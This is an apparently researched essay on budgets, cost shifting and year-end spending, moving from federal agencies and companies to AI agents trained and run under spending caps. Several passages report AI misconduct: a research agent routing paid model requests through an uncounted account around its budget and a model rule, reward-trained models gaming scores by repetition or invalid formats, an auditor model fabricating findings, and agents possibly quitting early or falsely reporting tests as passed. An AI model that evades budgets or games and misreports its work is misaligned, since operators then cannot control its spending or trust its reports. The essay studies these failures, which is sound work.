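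Health economists often use "cost shifting" in a different sense, to mean that a hospital charges private insurers more because public programmes pay less. Frakt reviewed that research in 2011 and concluded that such shifting happened only at low levels. A cost can be shifted only if someone will absorb it, and a hospital that already charges private insurers as much as it can cannot raise its prices further.

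### Relabelling costs in the laboratory

Companies and hospitals rarely reveal which costs they have relabelled, but an experimenter can observe relabelling directly. In *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?* (Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens, 2019), one participant played an investor and another a manager. If the investor put money in, the experimenters multiplied it by ten, then subtracted a random production cost that only the manager saw. The manager took part of what remained as personal pay and returned the rest to the investor.

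The manager also sent the investor a report in one of three forms. The first showed only the amount returned. The second listed production costs and the manager's pay separately, and the experimenters ensured that both figures were true. In the third, the manager decided how much to list under each heading and could therefore present pay as a production cost, a practice accountants call classification shifting.

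Managers returned more money when the report revealed their true pay. When they could choose the labels, they relabelled some of their pay as production costs and returned no more than managers whose pay was hidden in a single total. Those who relabelled more tended to return less. On average, managers didn't consider the relabelling dishonest, but investors did. Investors also underestimated how much pay managers relabelled.

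In a second experiment, managers could avoid a false statement by choosing the report that showed only a total. About 70% chose the itemised report anyway. More than half of all managers chose it and then manipulated it, but they relabelled less than in the first experiment.

These managers gained no money by relabelling and were dealing with anonymous strangers, so they seem to have done it to look good. The false labels therefore weren't gaming in the strict sense, but the result suggests a risk in any system where spenders label their own costs. An agent working on two tasks might read the same large set of files for both. If only one task has a cap and the agent chooses which one to charge, it could charge all the reading to the uncapped task.

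### A research agent that used an uncounted account

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the only published case of an AI agent moving paid work to an account that its budget didn't cover. The agents' task was to do research to improve another AI model's test scores. In the main experiment, each agent had $500 to spend on services such as training and testing the model. The agent's own thinking was billed separately.

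In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 made 15 successful requests to AI models through that separate account. The requests totalled about 102,000 tokens, which would have cost about six cents at list prices, and none of this counted against the agent's service budget.

The budget meter couldn't have caught this because it recorded nothing. A second AI agent, which was monitoring each research agent's record and its activity on the services in real time, reported the requests. The researchers then stopped the run before the research agent had submitted any work, and excluded the run from their results.

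The experiment compared how much different agents could achieve with the same money. Help from outside the budget would have made the comparison unfair, a more serious problem than the six-cent loss.

The case shows that a current agent can do this without anyone asking it to, but it is weak evidence of how often agents do it. Meng and colleagues report on 41 other runs, so the rate across all runs would be one in 42, or about 2%. Only 13 of those other runs used Opus 5 as the researcher, so the rate for Opus 5 would be one in 14, or about 7%. Only seven gave Opus 5 the same freedom to change the model's data, training and harness together, so the rate under those conditions would be one in eight, or about 12%. These figures are right only if the monitor missed nothing and Meng and colleagues discarded no other runs.

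The motive is equally unclear. The agent made the requests shortly after starting, so it wasn't running out of money, and agents in the main experiment typically finished with money left. The requests also got around a rule about which model the agent could use to produce training examples. The agent may have wanted access to other models, or it may have been exploring what its environment allowed. If it was trying to save money, such requests should become more common as the budget gets tighter, but one run isn't enough to tell whether they do.

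Even so, the case suggests a limit to Ramp's tests, since an agent that doesn't ask for more money may still find a way to work without spending its own.

### Audits that looked for something else

All the systems that agents submitted in Meng and colleagues' study passed three audits. The first looked for overlap between the training data and the test questions, and the second checked where the trained model had come from. In the third, a language model reviewed the submission and the record of the run. None of the audits specifically targeted budget evasion, so passing them is only limited evidence that the agents didn't evade their budgets.

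*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models much stronger reasons to evade a cap. Each agent had to label millions of items, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens and ten hours. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent used up its tokens and the harness stopped it. In eight of those runs, it hadn't delivered a complete set of answers.

Some of these agents would have gained a lot from extra tokens. When the researchers repeated the 21 runs without stopping them at the cap, Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

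Sonthalia and colleagues don't report any agent getting around the token count, but their audit looked for leaked answers. It found one case, in which an agent knowingly used a detector trained partly on the test data. Nobody seems to have searched as carefully for budget evasion, though such a search might have found nothing.

The agent also had less opportunity for evasion, because the harness counted both its own thinking and any further calls it made to its model, whereas RSIGym did not count the agent's thinking. With only one case of evasion between the two studies, we can't tell whether that difference mattered.

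### Costs that the meter omits

An agent can shift costs without using a second account or breaking a rule. Every meter leaves something out, and an agent that reduces its metered usage may use more of whatever is left out.

Sonthalia and colleagues wanted agents to move costs outside the token budget. The budget excluded work on a graphics processor (GPU) that the researchers supplied, and they hoped agents would use it to replace expensive calls to a large model with something cheaper, such as a small model trained for the job. Asking Opus 5 to judge every item in a shopping-search task would have cost an estimated $17,273. Working as an agent, Opus 5 completed the task for a reported $26.28 and kept about 82% of its accuracy score.

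That reported cost seems to cover only the use of the large model. If the GPU rented for $2 an hour, the full ten hours would add $20, which is negligible beside $17,273 but many times the 83 cents that the same task reportedly cost with a cheaper model, GLM 5.3 Flash. The GPU work is a success for an operator who wants to reduce spending on large models, but one who wants to limit the total cost of a job would need to count the GPU rental too.

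The unit of a budget can also decide which way of working looks cheap. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, gave agents separate budgets for steps, tool calls and the tokens they wrote. A step was one turn, however much the agent wrote in it. Suppose an agent has to look up ten orders:

| Method | Steps | Tool calls | Tokens written |
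|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one order per turn | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Plan at length, then write one script for all ten | 1 | 10 | 5,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from what each budget counts. The script uses a tenth of the steps, two and a half times the tokens, and the same number of tool calls. An agent therefore has a reason to use it under a step budget, a reason to avoid it under a token budget, and no reason either way under a tool-call budget. Lamb and colleagues told agents with a step budget that a whole block of code counted as one step, so they should group their calls. They told agents with a tool-call budget that thinking did not count against it. An agent that followed this advice would be doing as it was told, even if it used more tokens.

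RSIGym's budget had a similar gap. An agent's $500 covered only its experiments, so it could think for hours about which one to run without using any of the budget. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better overall than GPT-6 Astra and charged less to the service budget, but it took about twice as long. The published spending leaves out the cost of the agents' own thinking, so we can't tell which was cheaper overall.

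A meter can also miss part of a cost it should count. Khan warns that some reasoning models produce hidden thinking tokens, which the provider bills for but the limit on reply length doesn't restrict. A harness that reserves money based on that limit may therefore reserve too little. This can happen without any intent on the agent's part, but if a developer trained a model to keep its visible replies short, the model might do more of its work in hidden thinking.

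Some harnesses count much more. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes one that tracks model and tool calls, data read and written, processor time, and memory, among other things. It charges all usage to the process responsible and to every process above it in the chain, so starting another process doesn't hide the usage. This leaves fewer uncounted places to move costs to, though the harness still counts only what the computer does.

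The largest cost that a spending cap leaves out may be people's time. Suppose an agent saves $0.50 by skipping its tests, and a reviewer who costs $60 an hour then needs five extra minutes to find the mistake. The run looks $0.50 cheaper, but the whole job costs $4.50 more. An agent can also save tokens by asking its user a question it could have answered itself. This may be sensible when the user knows the answer, but expensive when the user has to look it up.

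Few budgets seem to include the time people spend helping agents, but some projects record when people step in. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a project in which agents do chemical engineering work, records each session's cost in dollars and keeps a separate log of human actions. The log lists every answer to an agent's question, every manual fix and every change to the agent's instructions, with the reason for each. To include these actions in the cost, an operator would also need to know how many minutes each one took.

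## Do people and agents spend what is left of a budget?

A budget that is about to lapse tempts its holder to spend what is left, which is the opposite of cost shifting. US federal agencies generally have to return whatever they haven't committed by 30 September, so officials gain nothing by saving money. An AI agent's cap also lapses, often within hours.

### The last week of September

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. Their 2013 working paper on the same question covers 14.6 million purchases between 2004 and 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. If agencies had spread their spending evenly, 1.9% of it would have fallen in the last week, but 8.7% did, and every major agency showed some surge.

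A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the two economists that he got a phone call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast. The caller asked whether the officer could use some money in the three hours he had left. The data fit his account. On the last day of the year, spending on contracts under $100,000 jumped by 75% in the Pacific time zone, while larger contracts there showed no such effect.

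A surge like this can begin with sensible caution. Suppose an agency has $100 for the year and knows that an emergency costing $60 may arise in the second half. It spends $40 in the first half, putting off some mildly useful purchases, and keeps $60 in reserve. If there is no emergency, ordinary work takes $40 and the agency has $20 left. It gets nothing for returning the money, so it buys office furniture that is worth $8 to it. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when it is worth less to the agency than the money costs society, and in their model some wasteful spending happens even if Congress never punishes an agency for saving.

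### Were the late purchases worse?

To find out, the economists looked at 686 large information technology (IT) projects, worth $130 billion, that the government rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Projects rated below 4 made up 48.7% of the spending on projects that began in the last week of the year, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. A few very large, low-rated projects account for much of that gap. When each project counts equally, 10.6% of last-week projects were rated below 4, compared with 5.7% of the others.

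Bad management by the officials who leave contracts until September seems unlikely to explain the difference. When Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same contracting office, late projects still did worse by a similar amount. It also seems unlikely that the chief information officers who helped rate the projects remembered the September rush and marked late projects down for it, because the gap was about as large where the officer had been at the agency for three years or less.

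Haste may partly explain the decline. In the last week, competitive contracts were more likely to attract only one bid, which suggests that officials had less time to find bidders. The data can't show how much of the decline came from haste and how much from agencies buying things they had earlier decided weren't worth the money.

### What happened when an agency could keep the money

Since 1992 the Department of Justice has been able to move some unspent money into a fund for IT and related projects, and use it over the following years. It has no such arrangement for most other purchases, which makes for a useful comparison. Liebman and Mahoney give these shares of annual spending in the last week of the year:

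| | IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department rushed its other purchases about as much as everyone else did, so its staff don't seem to have been unusually disciplined. The surge was much smaller only where the money could carry over. Only one of the department's 15 rated IT projects began in the last week. That project had the department's highest rating, but one project is too few to show whether the projects also got better.

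Letting an agency carry money over works only if the agency thinks it might keep the money. If Congress cut the next budget by a dollar for every dollar saved, the agency would go back to spending everything. Agencies have some reason to worry about this, since in 2008 Senator Tom Coburn criticised the Department of Justice for rolling over unspent money instead of returning it to taxpayers. But in the economists' simulations, even a one-in-four chance of keeping the money produced more than half the benefit of certainty, because a chance of having the money next year is worth more than buying something almost useless today.

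### Stockpiles and leftover advertisements

Some late spending does little harm. In *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets* (2007), Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West studied 31 US Army hospitals over five years and found that administrators seemed to stockpile medicines and other supplies towards the end of the year. According to a Newswise press release about the research, *Study of army hospitals shows increased but not unwise end of year spending*, average monthly spending was $6.1 million to $6.9 million for most of the year, rose to $7.7 million in September, and fell to $5.3 million in October and $5.6 million in November.

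The average for September and October is $6.5 million, the middle of the ordinary range, as expected if the hospitals had bought October's supplies a month early. But the drop at the start of the year was larger than the September spike. Balakrishnan and colleagues take this as a sign that managers were also building a reserve against surprises, much like the cautious agency with its $60.

The researchers didn't consider the spending wasteful, since the hospitals would have needed the supplies anyway and weren't splurging on furniture or computers. Spending on that sort of thing did surge across the federal government as a whole. The two studies are compatible, because a hospital can use spare money to stock up on medicine, while an office with no useful stock to build up has worse options.

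Companies also spend what is left of their advertising budgets. Décaire and Sosyura, in *On a Spending Spree*, followed 539 firms from 2010 to 2019 and inferred each manager's budget from the previous year's spending. Managers who were under budget spent, on average, 88% of the remaining surplus in the last four weeks of the financial year. The resulting advertisements generated less revenue and cost more per viewer than the same managers' advertisements after the year ended. When a firm moved its year-end from June to December, the weak advertisements moved to December as well, so the season doesn't explain the pattern.

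Managers whose budgets lapsed between mid-May and the end of June were an exception. American broadcasters sell the best television slots for the coming year in those weeks, so these managers had something good to buy. They didn't rush their spending, and their late advertisements did no worse than their earlier ones.

Managers who had already used up their budgets cut spending by 46% in the last month, regardless of the opportunities that came up. This may matter as much as the spending spree to a company considering hard caps, because the same rigid budget led one department to waste money and another to miss opportunities.

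### How the ratchet works

Décaire and Sosyura also found that managers who left money unspent tended to get less the following year. This is the ratchet, and a simple version of it makes the next cap a weighted average of the present cap and present spending:

next cap = (1 − w) × present cap + w × present spending

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the cap never changes, and at 1 it equals whatever the team just spent. Suppose w is 0.5 and two teams each start with a cap of $100. Both have work that costs $80 per period, but the second team always spends up to its cap.

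| Period | Thrifty team's cap | It spends | Other team's cap | It spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $80 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $90.00 | $80 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $85.00 | $80 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | $82.50 | | $100 | |

If the work in period 4 costs $95, the thrifty team runs out of money. The other team wasted $60 over three periods, but it can finish the job.

A dollar saved today lowers the next cap by w, the one after by w(1 − w), then by w(1 − w)², and so on. These amounts add up to one dollar. So if later spending stays the same, a team eventually loses a dollar of allowance for each dollar it saves. A smaller w only spreads the loss over more periods.

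The formula has another defect when the cap is hard. Spending can barely exceed the cap, so the average can go down but hardly ever up. The cost of an agent's work varies a good deal by chance, as Smékal's identical reruns showed. Cheap runs would therefore keep lowering the cap towards the cost of the cheapest run, even if nobody was trying to game the budget.

School budgets seem to ratchet upward. *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances* (Lee and Plummer, 2007) examined 1,034 Texas school districts and found that overspending raised the next budget by more than the same amount of underspending lowered it. The effect was stronger where districts faced less competition and voters had less influence. These districts could exceed their budgets, and on average they gained from doing so.

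Much of the other research on ratchets concerns profit targets, where a manager who does well this year faces a harder target next year. *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2013) summarises the best-known study, *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting and its effect on managers' discretionary accrual choices* (Leone and Rock, 2002). That study found that targets rose more after managers beat them than they fell after managers missed them by the same amount. Managers used accruals, accounting entries that record income or costs before the cash moves, to offset temporary gains so that a lucky year didn't permanently raise their target.

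This pattern isn't universal. Van der Stede, citing his own later research on earnings targets, calls the usual story "only half true at best". According to Aranda and colleagues, a 2012 study found that poorly performing companies raised targets after a good year, while well-performing companies lowered them after a bad one. Some firms also seem to deliberately avoid using all the information from past performance, which leaves managers with a reason to do well. Anyone setting spending caps could show the same restraint, so they can choose whether to create a ratchet.

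### Agents leave money unspent

Meng and colleagues tested research agents that could check their balance at any time and lost whatever remained of their $500 when they submitted their work. Each agent did five runs. The score below is how much of the gap to a perfect result the agent closed, on average.

| Agent | Spent, out of $2,500 | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6.5% | 0.21 |
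| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43.8% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 53.7% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76.4% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83.3% | 0.45 |

On two of the five tests, GPT-6 Sol, unlike any federal agency, left most of its money unspent and submitted a system without completing any trial evaluation of it. Time limits weren't the reason, because every run ended when the agent chose to stop.

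A manager facing a ratchet has a reason to spend money even on something worthless, because spending it protects next year's allowance. An agent normally has no such reason. Its next run usually starts without any memory of this one, and a larger cap on that run would not benefit the agent working now.

The other motive doesn't depend on a ratchet. Spending money that is about to lapse costs its holder nothing, so anyone who cares about the result should keep spending as long as there is some hope of improving it. The agents had this motive, at least in the sense that their task was to raise a score, but several stopped early anyway. GPT-6 Sol spent the least and came last, so it might have done better by spending more. Among the four best agents, though, higher spending didn't reliably bring a higher score.

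Meng and colleagues then gave Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra $1,000 per run on two of the tests. None of the four runs spent the full amount. Three scored higher than before, two of them only slightly. In the fourth, Opus 5's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fell from 27% to 21%. It had spent $440 of its earlier $500 budget and now spent $869 of the $1,000, almost the same share.

With only one run at each budget, the drop in score could easily be chance. The extra spending might be chance too, but the models that Wu and colleagues tested also spent more when they had a larger budget. An agent could be treating its budget as a hint about how much effort to put into the job. That wouldn't be gaming, but the operator would still pay for the extra spending, so a generous cap may cost more than a tight one even on jobs that never come near the limit.

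The totals don't show timing, so an agent might still have spent faster towards the end of its run. An agent could also have a stake in its next budget if it worked through a series of jobs in a single session, or if its instructions told it to protect its team's funding. A direct test would give agents ten jobs in a row, each with a known cost well below the cap. For half of the agents, the next cap would follow the weighted-average formula, and for the other half it would stay fixed. If the first group made more pointless calls after learning the rule, the ratchet would be the likely cause.

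### From leaderboards to caps

The teams that own the agents already have a stake in the next budget, and for a while some employers gave them another reason to spend more. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes companies that ranked employees on leaderboards by how many tokens they used, a contest known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, workers competed to use the most tokens. Such a leaderboard encourages waste even without a ratchet, because it rewards consumption directly. An employee could climb it by having an agent redo finished work.

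By June 2026 similar companies were cutting back. Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and Meta, Uber, Walmart and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI. The Information, a technology news site, reported that AT&T had limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The companies cut back because of the cost, which Constantin puts at $7,500 per employee per month at the most enthusiastic firms.

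A race to use tokens is good evidence that workers had a motive to inflate their use, but weaker evidence of how much of that use was worthless. Some of those workers were presumably learning to do useful things with the tools, which was the purpose of the leaderboards. Data on whether use fell when Amazon's leaderboard disappeared would be more informative, if Amazon didn't introduce new limits at the same time.

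If a company ranks its staff by token consumption one year and sets caps from past use the next, the employees who wasted the most tokens start with the largest allowances, and everyone else learns that using less was a mistake. A team that expects caps to be set this way again then has a reason to keep its agents running in December, just as a federal office has a reason to spend what is left of its budget in September, before the fiscal year ends.

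### The argument against rationing

*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece written with Joe Mohen, argues that companies should compare what a finished piece of work costs with AI to what it cost before, instead of asking how many tokens each employee should get. Its main example is a website that an agency had quoted $60,000 to build. Three employees with no experience of building websites made one in three days, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens.

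Both authors run businesses, one of them called AI Economics, and they picked their own examples. The few hundred dollars also doesn't include nine days of the employees' time, but the gap is so wide that adding their wages would hardly close it. A strict monthly token cap might have stopped the project halfway.

Their figures also show why a uniform cap gives most people more than they need while stopping the heaviest users. They estimate that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 worth of tokens a month. The consulting firm Accenture says that in nearly every deployment it has examined, fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for the vast majority of the bill.

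Accenture advised companies against blanket cuts in July. But in October, according to 404 Media, a technology news outlet whose reporting Cohen cites, it began to fund $29 a month per person centrally for the use of Claude, and anything above that had to be charged to a project. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture denies that it put a firm limit on access. It has also written that some of its environments get hundreds of requests a day to lift individual spending limits. Each request is a chance to ask for more than is needed.

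Judging finished work would remove the reward for wasting tokens, since pointless use makes the work look more expensive. But it would depend heavily on how finished work is defined. The federal IT projects show the risk. Liebman and Mahoney found that projects begun in the last week of the year scored no worse than others on cost or punctuality. They scored lower only when chief information officers judged how likely each project was to achieve its goals.

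## What does training under a budget teach an agent?

A spending cap doesn't change a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. After the harness stops a run at its cap, the next run starts with the same model. A cap can affect later behaviour only if something carries over from one run to the next.

### How a cap could affect later runs

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to train an agent to respond to a budget. A developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score falls as costs rise, training favours cheaper ways of working.

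A limit can affect training even when the score doesn't depend on spending, because a run that hits the limit usually fails. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, saw signs of this when they trained two small models on mathematics problems. They gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for brevity. The answers grew until many ran past the models' context window of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. The share of answers that overran then levelled off below 100%, which suggests the limit had begun to restrain their length.

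Developers also train models on records of earlier runs, usually after discarding the failures. Yeo and colleagues trained their models on another model's solutions and kept only those with the right answer. A cap can skew such a collection toward shortcuts, even if nobody rewards the agent for taking them. Suppose a company logs 1,000 runs, and the agent skips its tests in 60 of them. The cap stops 400 runs, but none of those 60, because skipping tests saves money. If the company trains its next model on the 600 finished runs, 10% of the examples show an agent skipping tests, compared with 6% of all runs.

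Stored notes and revised prompts can change an agent's behaviour without any training. After a cap stops a run, an agent with a memory file might write that running all the tests is too expensive, and it would read that note in later runs. A developer who studied the logs might add similar advice to the agent's instructions. These changes are easier to find and undo than changes to the weights because they are in plain text.

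Finally, operators choose which agents to keep. If a company tries several versions and keeps those with the lowest bills, money-saving habits become more common even though no version has learned anything. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this kind of selection mathematically, treating an agent's copies or successive versions as a lineage that grows or dies out depending on which actions people reward. All the copies face the same situation, so if they all take an action that people don't reward, none survives, however large the lineage.

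The model isn't about budgets, but its logic applies to any habit that affects which agents people keep. An operator sees the bill immediately but may not notice a skipped test for months.

Operators can also mistake a lucky run for an efficient agent. If an operator ran ten identical agents once each, the variation Smékal measured between identical reruns implies that the cheapest would cost about a third less than usual. The operator would gain nothing by keeping that agent, since it is the same as the other nine.

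### Scoring a run against its budget

Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these routes to study, because an experimenter can write the scoring rule and observe what the model learns from it. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, compared eleven scoring rules, ten that included a budget and one that ignored it.

They trained two small versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps, the agent wrote Python code to carry out a user's errands. In BabyAI, it moved through a grid of rooms, opening doors and picking up objects, and could see only the area in front of it.

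The agent's instructions stated its total budget. After every turn, the harness told it how much remained:

remaining budget = previous remaining budget − cost of the turn

Depending on the experiment, the budget counted turns, calls to apps, or tokens that the agent wrote. At the end of the run, the researchers calculated the total cost as a share of the budget:

C = total cost ÷ budget

A run is within budget if C is at most 1. Each scoring rule combined C with the task's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The table shows seven of the rules, applied to runs that use 80% or 150% of the budget.

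| Scoring rule | Succeeds at 80% | Fails at 80% | Succeeds at 150% | Fails at 150% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the budget | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop the run at the limit | 1 | 0 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Give zero beyond the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give minus one beyond the limit | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Penalise overspending gradually | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Charge from the first turn | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
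| Combined penalty, at its highest price | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The gradual penalty is half of the overspend as a fraction of the budget, so a run that spends 150% of its budget loses ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The penalty stops growing at twice the budget. The penalty that applies from the first turn is half of C, up to a maximum of 1, so even a run within budget incurs a penalty.

The combined penalty is the gradual penalty plus a second penalty that is the same size however much the agent overspends. The researchers raised this second penalty whenever the agent overspent in more than 5% of its runs at a given budget and lowered it when the agent overspent less often. It could not exceed 0.5.

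Stopping the run is the closest of these rules to a hard cap. A stopped run earns a point only if the agent had already done what the task required.

### When failing pays better than finishing late

The minus-one rule scores a run that fails within budget higher than one that succeeds slightly over budget. Lamb and colleagues took the rule from the developers of Kimi K3, the model that Smékal tested, so it is relevant outside the laboratory.

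In this study, the agent attempted the same task with the same budget eight times, and training reinforced what it did in the runs that scored above the group's average. Suppose one run fails within budget and the other seven overspend, but three of those seven complete the task. Under the zero rule, all eight runs score 0, so none beats the average and the agent learns nothing from them.

Under the minus-one rule, the average is

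(0 − 7) ÷ 8 = −0.875.

The run that failed within budget scores 0.875 above the average, so training makes its behaviour more likely. The three successful runs score 0.125 below the average, so their behaviour becomes less likely.

The same rule can make it worthwhile to give up. Suppose an agent is near its limit. If it continues, it has a 30% chance of finishing within budget, a 20% chance of failing within budget, and a 50% chance of going over. Stopping now scores 0. Continuing scores 0.30 on average under the zero rule, but

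0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.50 × (−1) = −0.20

under the minus-one rule. An agent trained to maximise its score should therefore stop, even if it has a good chance of finishing on time. More generally, continuing pays only if the agent is more likely to succeed within budget than to exceed it.

This caution is useful to an operator who has no other way to limit spending, but much less useful when a harness enforces a hard cap, because the harness already prevents the overspending that the agent avoids by giving up.

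Penalizing spending from the first turn can also make quitting the higher-scoring choice. An agent that has used half its budget scores −0.25 if it gives up. If it uses the other half, its average score is its chance of success minus 0.5, so continuing scores better only if that chance is above 25%. An operator may want this, since agents tend to keep working on hopeless tasks. But the threshold should depend on how much a finished task is worth, and a single scoring rule sets the same threshold for a trivial errand and an urgent repair.

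The combined penalty does not reward a failure more than a late success. Each of its two parts subtracts at most 0.5, so a successful run never scores below 0, however much it costs.

### What the trained agents learned

Before this training, the agents often failed to stay within their budgets. With a budget of 36 turns in AppWorld, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. The better budget rules raised both the share of tasks completed within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget.

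Agents that saw the budget during training but earned points only for success spent roughly the same amount whatever the budget was, although they spent more on harder tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that untrained agents largely ignore a stated budget, and it suggests that agents ignore budgets only until developers reward them for paying attention. The larger model's training took 120 updates, or about 7,700 practice runs, which is little by a frontier developer's standards.

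For each rule, Lamb and colleagues calculated how far its success rate within budget fell short of the best rule's, averaged over budgets and over eight combinations of model, environment and type of budget:

| Scoring rule | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Combined penalty | 2.9 |
| Give zero beyond the limit | 3.3 |
| Charge from the first turn | 3.8 |
| Give minus one beyond the limit | 6.0 |
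| Stop the run at the limit | 7.6 |
| Penalise overspending gradually | 14.0 |

Stopping a run at the budget limit did worse than letting it continue and giving it zero reward. When the harness stops a run, the actions that would have followed never appear in the training data, so training cannot discourage them. A harness can therefore keep every training run within budget without the agent learning to stop on its own.

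The gradual penalty did worst, perhaps because a successful run could exceed its budget by half and still earn 0.75 points. The combined penalty includes the same gradual penalty, so its fixed part seems to explain why it did better.

These rankings are tentative because the researchers trained most agents only once for each rule and setting. When they repeated training under the gradual penalty with different random starting conditions, success rates at intermediate budgets varied by around ten points, much more than the 2.7-point gap between the zero and minus-one rules.

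The agents' new habits also carried over to new budgets and tasks. Agents trained on AppWorld with a limited number of turns responded to budgets they had never seen. Without further training, they made better use of limited turns in ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. Bad budgeting habits might carry over in the same way.

No rule made the agents stay within budget every time. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

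### Did the agents quit early or shift their costs?

Agents trained under the minus-one rule generally stayed within budget most often, but completed fewer tasks within budget than those trained under the zero rule. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty made the agents hesitate near the limit. We would expect this from the arithmetic, but the researchers did not measure early quitting separately.

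Its two main measures do put an upper bound on how often the agent quit early. If 90% of runs stay within budget and 60% succeed within budget, the agent can have quit early in at most 30%. In some of that 30%, the agent would have stopped because it mistakenly judged the task complete.

In AppWorld, these cases are easy to confuse because an agent ends a run with the command "complete_task" whether it has finished or given up.

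In BabyAI, a run ends when the agent completes its mission or reaches 50 turns. The largest budget was 34 turns, so an agent seems to have no way to give up within budget. If the minus-one rule reduced success in AppWorld but not in BabyAI, quitting would be a likely reason. The averages pool the two environments, so they can't show whether this happened.

The evidence is clearer that agents economised on what the budget counted. When turns were limited, they followed the advice to group their app calls. With 15 turns, agents trained only for success made 1.03 calls per turn, while those trained under three of the budget rules averaged 1.63 to 1.76. They grouped even more calls together when they had only ten turns.

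The agents trained only for success had the same advice but hardly used it, so the other agents seem to have learned to follow it from their reward. The researchers never trained agents without the advice, so it's unclear whether agents would have discovered the method themselves.

Combining calls can carry a risk that the budget doesn't measure. AppWorld's general instructions were to write small pieces of code and make sure everything worked before any irreversible change. In one training run, an agent with two turns left put several delete commands into a single piece of code. The commands didn't depend on one another, so combining them may have been sensible. But checking the result after each deletion takes an extra turn each time. In BabyAI, an agent that combined moves saw nothing until it had made them all.

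Thinking also didn't count toward a turn budget, but Lamb and colleagues don't report whether agents thought more to save turns. They limited thinking to 768 tokens for the larger model and 512 for the smaller one, which left agents little room to do so. A model without that limit could do far more of its work in thought, so these results are weak evidence of how training would affect it.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

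Models also learn to collect points without doing what the points were meant to encourage. Yeo and colleagues produced an example when they tried to control the length of a model's reasoning. Their new score always ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Shorter correct answers scored higher than longer ones. The order was reversed for wrong answers, because the researchers wanted the model to think longer about problems it couldn't yet solve.

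The score treated longer reasoning as a measure of effort. At first, training became more stable and accuracy rose. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, which was easier than reasoning further. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

The researchers then penalised repeated phrases, which made the reasoning shorter and improved results on other tests. The incentive to repeat was strongest while the model was still getting many questions wrong, because at that stage most of its answers earned a higher reward for being long.

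This score encouraged spending, whereas a budget discourages it, so the result doesn't show that a cap would make a model repeat itself. But the score substituted an easily measured quantity for what the developer wanted, and low cost can substitute for efficiency in the same way. A model can lower its costs by finding a faster method or by leaving out part of the work, and a score based on the visible result rewards both if the omission doesn't show.

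Lin and colleagues saw a different failure when they trained a small model to forecast costs without first showing it correct examples. They report that the model not only collapsed into calling every task impossible but also exploited the score by giving answers in an invalid format. Examples fixed the format, but a higher score still didn't always mean better forecasts. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised its average score from 0.006 to 0.155 after training on examples and then by reinforcement learning, yet none of its predicted ranges contained the true cost on the tasks that could succeed. Its points must have come from recognising impossible tasks, which is easier than estimating a cost.

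A model can also learn to describe work it hasn't done. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. It learned to manufacture alarming findings when its score depended on how alarming they were, and to present conclusions it hadn't established when it earned a point for identifying a behaviour the researchers had planted.

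Comparing two investigations of the same model worked better than scoring each one separately. The researchers also had to include models with nothing hidden in them to keep the investigator from raising false alarms.

Nobody charged the investigator for its work, so it didn't report false findings to save money. A budget would add that motive. Writing that all tests passed takes a few tokens, while running the tests may take thousands. If the score depends on the agent's report and falls as the agent spends more, an unsupported claim gets the same credit as real work for less money. A grader that runs the tests itself removes this opportunity, but the agent can still skip work the grader doesn't check.

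### Habits that the score never mentions

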